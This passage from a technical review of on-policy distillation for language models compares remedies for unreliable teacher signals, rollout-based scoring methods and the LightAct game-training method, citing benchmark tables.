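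Truncation still trains on the student's text but leaves out the part where the teacher is unreliable. Wang and colleagues train on all of a correct response but only the beginning of an incorrect one. They cut it off where the teacher's average uncertainty on incorrect responses starts to exceed its uncertainty on correct ones. This outperformed plain self-distillation for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues instead start training with short responses and allow longer ones only while the student's predictions remain varied. Compared with training on 4,096 tokens throughout, this raised accuracy by 3.6 points and made responses about a third as long.

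Before distillation, Zhang and colleagues give the teacher unfinished student responses of random length and use reinforcement learning to reward it for reaching the correct answer. This training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 28.9% to 49.9% when it continued from half of a student's response, but lowered its accuracy from scratch by 6.6 points. In both pairs where they made the comparison, this method produced better students than the same amount of reinforcement learning on complete problems, so a teacher's own test score does not fully predict how well it will teach.

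The fourth remedy uses the task reward to decide which of the teacher's scores to trust. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, average the scores over each response. They keep a correct response only if its average is zero or above, and an incorrect one only if its average is zero or below. They drop incorrect responses with a positive average because training on them would make the errors more likely. The response "Add 11" has a wrong answer and an average of −0.37, so they would keep it. The filter needs no extra responses or teacher calculations, but it needs a way to check answers. It also keeps or drops each response whole, so it can discard useful scores along with misleading ones.

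Yu and colleagues still train the student to agree with the teacher, but they change the loss. Their method, TIDE, limits the penalty for tokens to which the teacher assigns very low probability, and directly trains the student on the teacher's 16 most probable tokens where the student gives them too little probability. This second part restores the label that DAgger provides for what the expert would have done.

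| Remedy | Teacher and student | Plain on-policy distillation | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted teacher | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-4B-Base | 31.5% | 35.3% |
| Adapted teacher | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and its 1.5B version | 30.2% | 33.2% |
| Adapted teacher | JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.0% | 42.8% |
| Reward filter | Qwen3-8B-Base after reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.7% | 45.9% |
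| Reward filter | Qwen3-8B-Base after reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.3% | 49.4% |
| TIDE | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 20.3% |
| TIDE | JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.7% | 46.7% |

The figures are average accuracies on mathematics benchmarks. The sets of benchmarks differ between the three methods, so only comparisons within a row are reliable.

TIDE's largest gain shows that plain distillation failed with that pair partly because of its particular loss, not because of learning from agreement in general. TIDE also cut the average response from 22,400 tokens to 7,300. Reinforcement learning on correct answers alone, with no teacher, reached 16.3% with the same student, so the badly matched teacher was worse than no teacher until the loss changed. With the JustRL teacher, plain distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning, 45.7% to 37.8%.

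The JustRL teacher is its own student after reinforcement learning, and with this pair TIDE and adapting the teacher each added at most about a point. The reward filter added five points when Qwen3-8B-Base learned from a version of itself that was also trained with reinforcement learning. Checking the student's answers may therefore add information that better agreement with the teacher does not, but no study has compared the three remedies on one pair of models.

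### Scoring by what happens next

The remedies above still train the student on a teacher's token probabilities. The alternative is to let a model continue after a token, a reasoning step or an action, and measure how good the result is.

*Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (Chang, Brantley and colleagues, 2023) adapts AggreVaTeD, the gradient version of AggreVaTe, to text. The student writes a response, a *guide model* rewrites it from a random point onward, and a reward function scores the result. A value network learns to predict the reward the guide would get from any point, and the student learns to prefer tokens after which the guide would score well. A related method replaces the mixed roll-outs of LOLS with two phases. The guide finishes the text in the first phase, and the student finishes it in the second, sometimes from openings the guide wrote.

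The guide in these experiments was the same fine-tuned model the student started from, sampling from its more probable words, so the student was not learning from a stronger model. The researchers tested their methods on writing positive film reviews, sentences containing given words, and summaries. As a group, the methods beat both supervised learning on reference texts and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Supervised learning is the agreement-based method here, but it trains on reference texts rather than the student's own, so the comparison does not isolate the value of measuring the guide's continuations. The researchers did not compare their methods with on-policy distillation.

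*Process rewards* apply the idea to the steps of a solution. Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method, judges an intermediate step by sampling completions from it. If six of eight completions sampled before a step are correct, but only two of eight sampled after it are, the estimated chance of success has fallen from 75% to 25%. This estimate depends on which model writes the completions. Setlur and colleagues call these models provers, and found them useful only when their success depended on the student's step. Their experiments compared process rewards with rewards for correct answers, but not with training the student to agree with the expert.

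Two recent studies use the student's own continuations to evaluate the teacher's guidance. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) arranges many of the student's responses to one prompt as a tree and estimates the chance of a correct answer after each possible token. The teacher's guidance is good at a point in the tree if the teacher puts more probability than the student on tokens that lead the student to success. Suppose the student succeeds 60% of the time after token A and 20% after token B. If it chooses each half the time, its overall success rate is 40%. Imitating a teacher that chooses B 70% of the time would lower this to 32%, even if B starts a more elegant solution that the teacher could finish. As in the narrow road example, the expert's choice is bad for a learner that cannot carry out the steps that come after it.

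*When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) turns a similar estimate into a training method. Measuring the student's success after each token the teacher suggests would require generating separate continuations, so the method reuses responses the student has already written, weighting them by the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, each response with that token at that position counts three times. The method is weak for tokens the student almost never writes, such as "Wait", because there are almost no responses to reuse.

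Zhao and Yu provide the most direct comparison with agreement-based training. They measure the teacher's continuations and use them to correct its scores. From each selected state, the teacher finishes the task eight times. They keep the state if enough attempts pass a check, such as agreement among the attempts or approval by another language model. They then put the shortest successful attempt in the original teacher's prompt and have the teacher score the rest of the student's run. They train a copy of the teacher to give the same scores without seeing that attempt, and use this copy to teach the student by ordinary on-policy distillation.

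| Teacher and student | Task | Teacher alone | Plain on-policy distillation | Corrected teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-4B | ALFWorld | 63.1% | 65.8% | 81.9% |
| | WebShop | 33.5% | 34.6% | 55.9% |
| | ScienceWorld | 32.0% | 34.6% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3-8B | ALFWorld | 42.3% | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| | WebShop | 2.9% | 20.3% | 30.4% |
| | ScienceWorld | 32.9% | 36.8% | 50.5% |

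With two smaller students included, distilling from the corrected teacher beat plain distillation in all twelve comparisons, by an average of 13.8 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gains are large and consistent. They probably come both from corrected scores that reflect how a run can end and from selecting the teacher's successful attempts. Selection must matter on WebShop, where the larger teacher rarely succeeded on its own. Preparation takes a lot of computation, up to 19,200 teacher runs (eight from each of up to 2,400 states). The student is still trained to agree with the teacher, so the result supports using continuations to improve the teacher's probabilities rather than abandoning them.

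### LightAct

LightAct, a method from November 2026, doesn't need a stronger model. In *What Makes a Good Move?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) trained models to play video games from screenshots. They collected 1,024 different states from 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles and merges equal ones. In each state they tried all four moves, and a frozen copy of the starting model chose the moves that followed. They ran four ten-move trials for each first move and used the average increase in the game's score as that move's value.

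In one state, moving left and moving right both gained 24 points immediately. After ten moves, the average gain was 67 points for left and 144 for right. LightAct rescales the values in each state so the worst move gets 0 and the best gets 1, which gave left 0.33 and right 1. Reinforcement learning then trained the model to choose moves with high values.

This is AggreVaTe's roll-out with the learner's initial policy in place of the expert, which amounts to one approximate step of policy iteration. However, the rescaling removes part of what makes cost-to-go useful. Within a state, a slightly worse move still scores almost as high as the best one. But a state where the best and worst moves differ by two points counts as much as one where they differ by 200, so training cannot concentrate on the decisions that matter most.

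The researchers tested the models on 170 tasks in 34 games and measured average progress towards each task's goal.

| Model | Progress before | Progress after | Tasks completed before | Tasks completed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 13.3% | 36.9% | 3.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 11.3% | 40.5% | 3.5% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.8% | 41.8% | 10.0% | 18.4% |

Training on one puzzle game produced large gains, but it is less clear what the models learned. The four-billion-parameter model improved most on running games, from 8.2% to 49.7%, where knowing which way to slide tiles is of little use. It also started below the two-billion-parameter model. Training gave no reward for invalid commands and little for moves that achieved nothing, so part of the gain may come from learning to issue valid commands and stop repeating useless ones.

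LightAct also had no baseline trained to agree with a stronger model. Trying every move in 1,024 states took up to about 147,000 decisions by the frozen model, while a stronger model could have labelled the same states with 1,024 decisions. Training on those labels, and separately on a reward for any valid move, would show how much of the improvement came from measuring what happened after each move.
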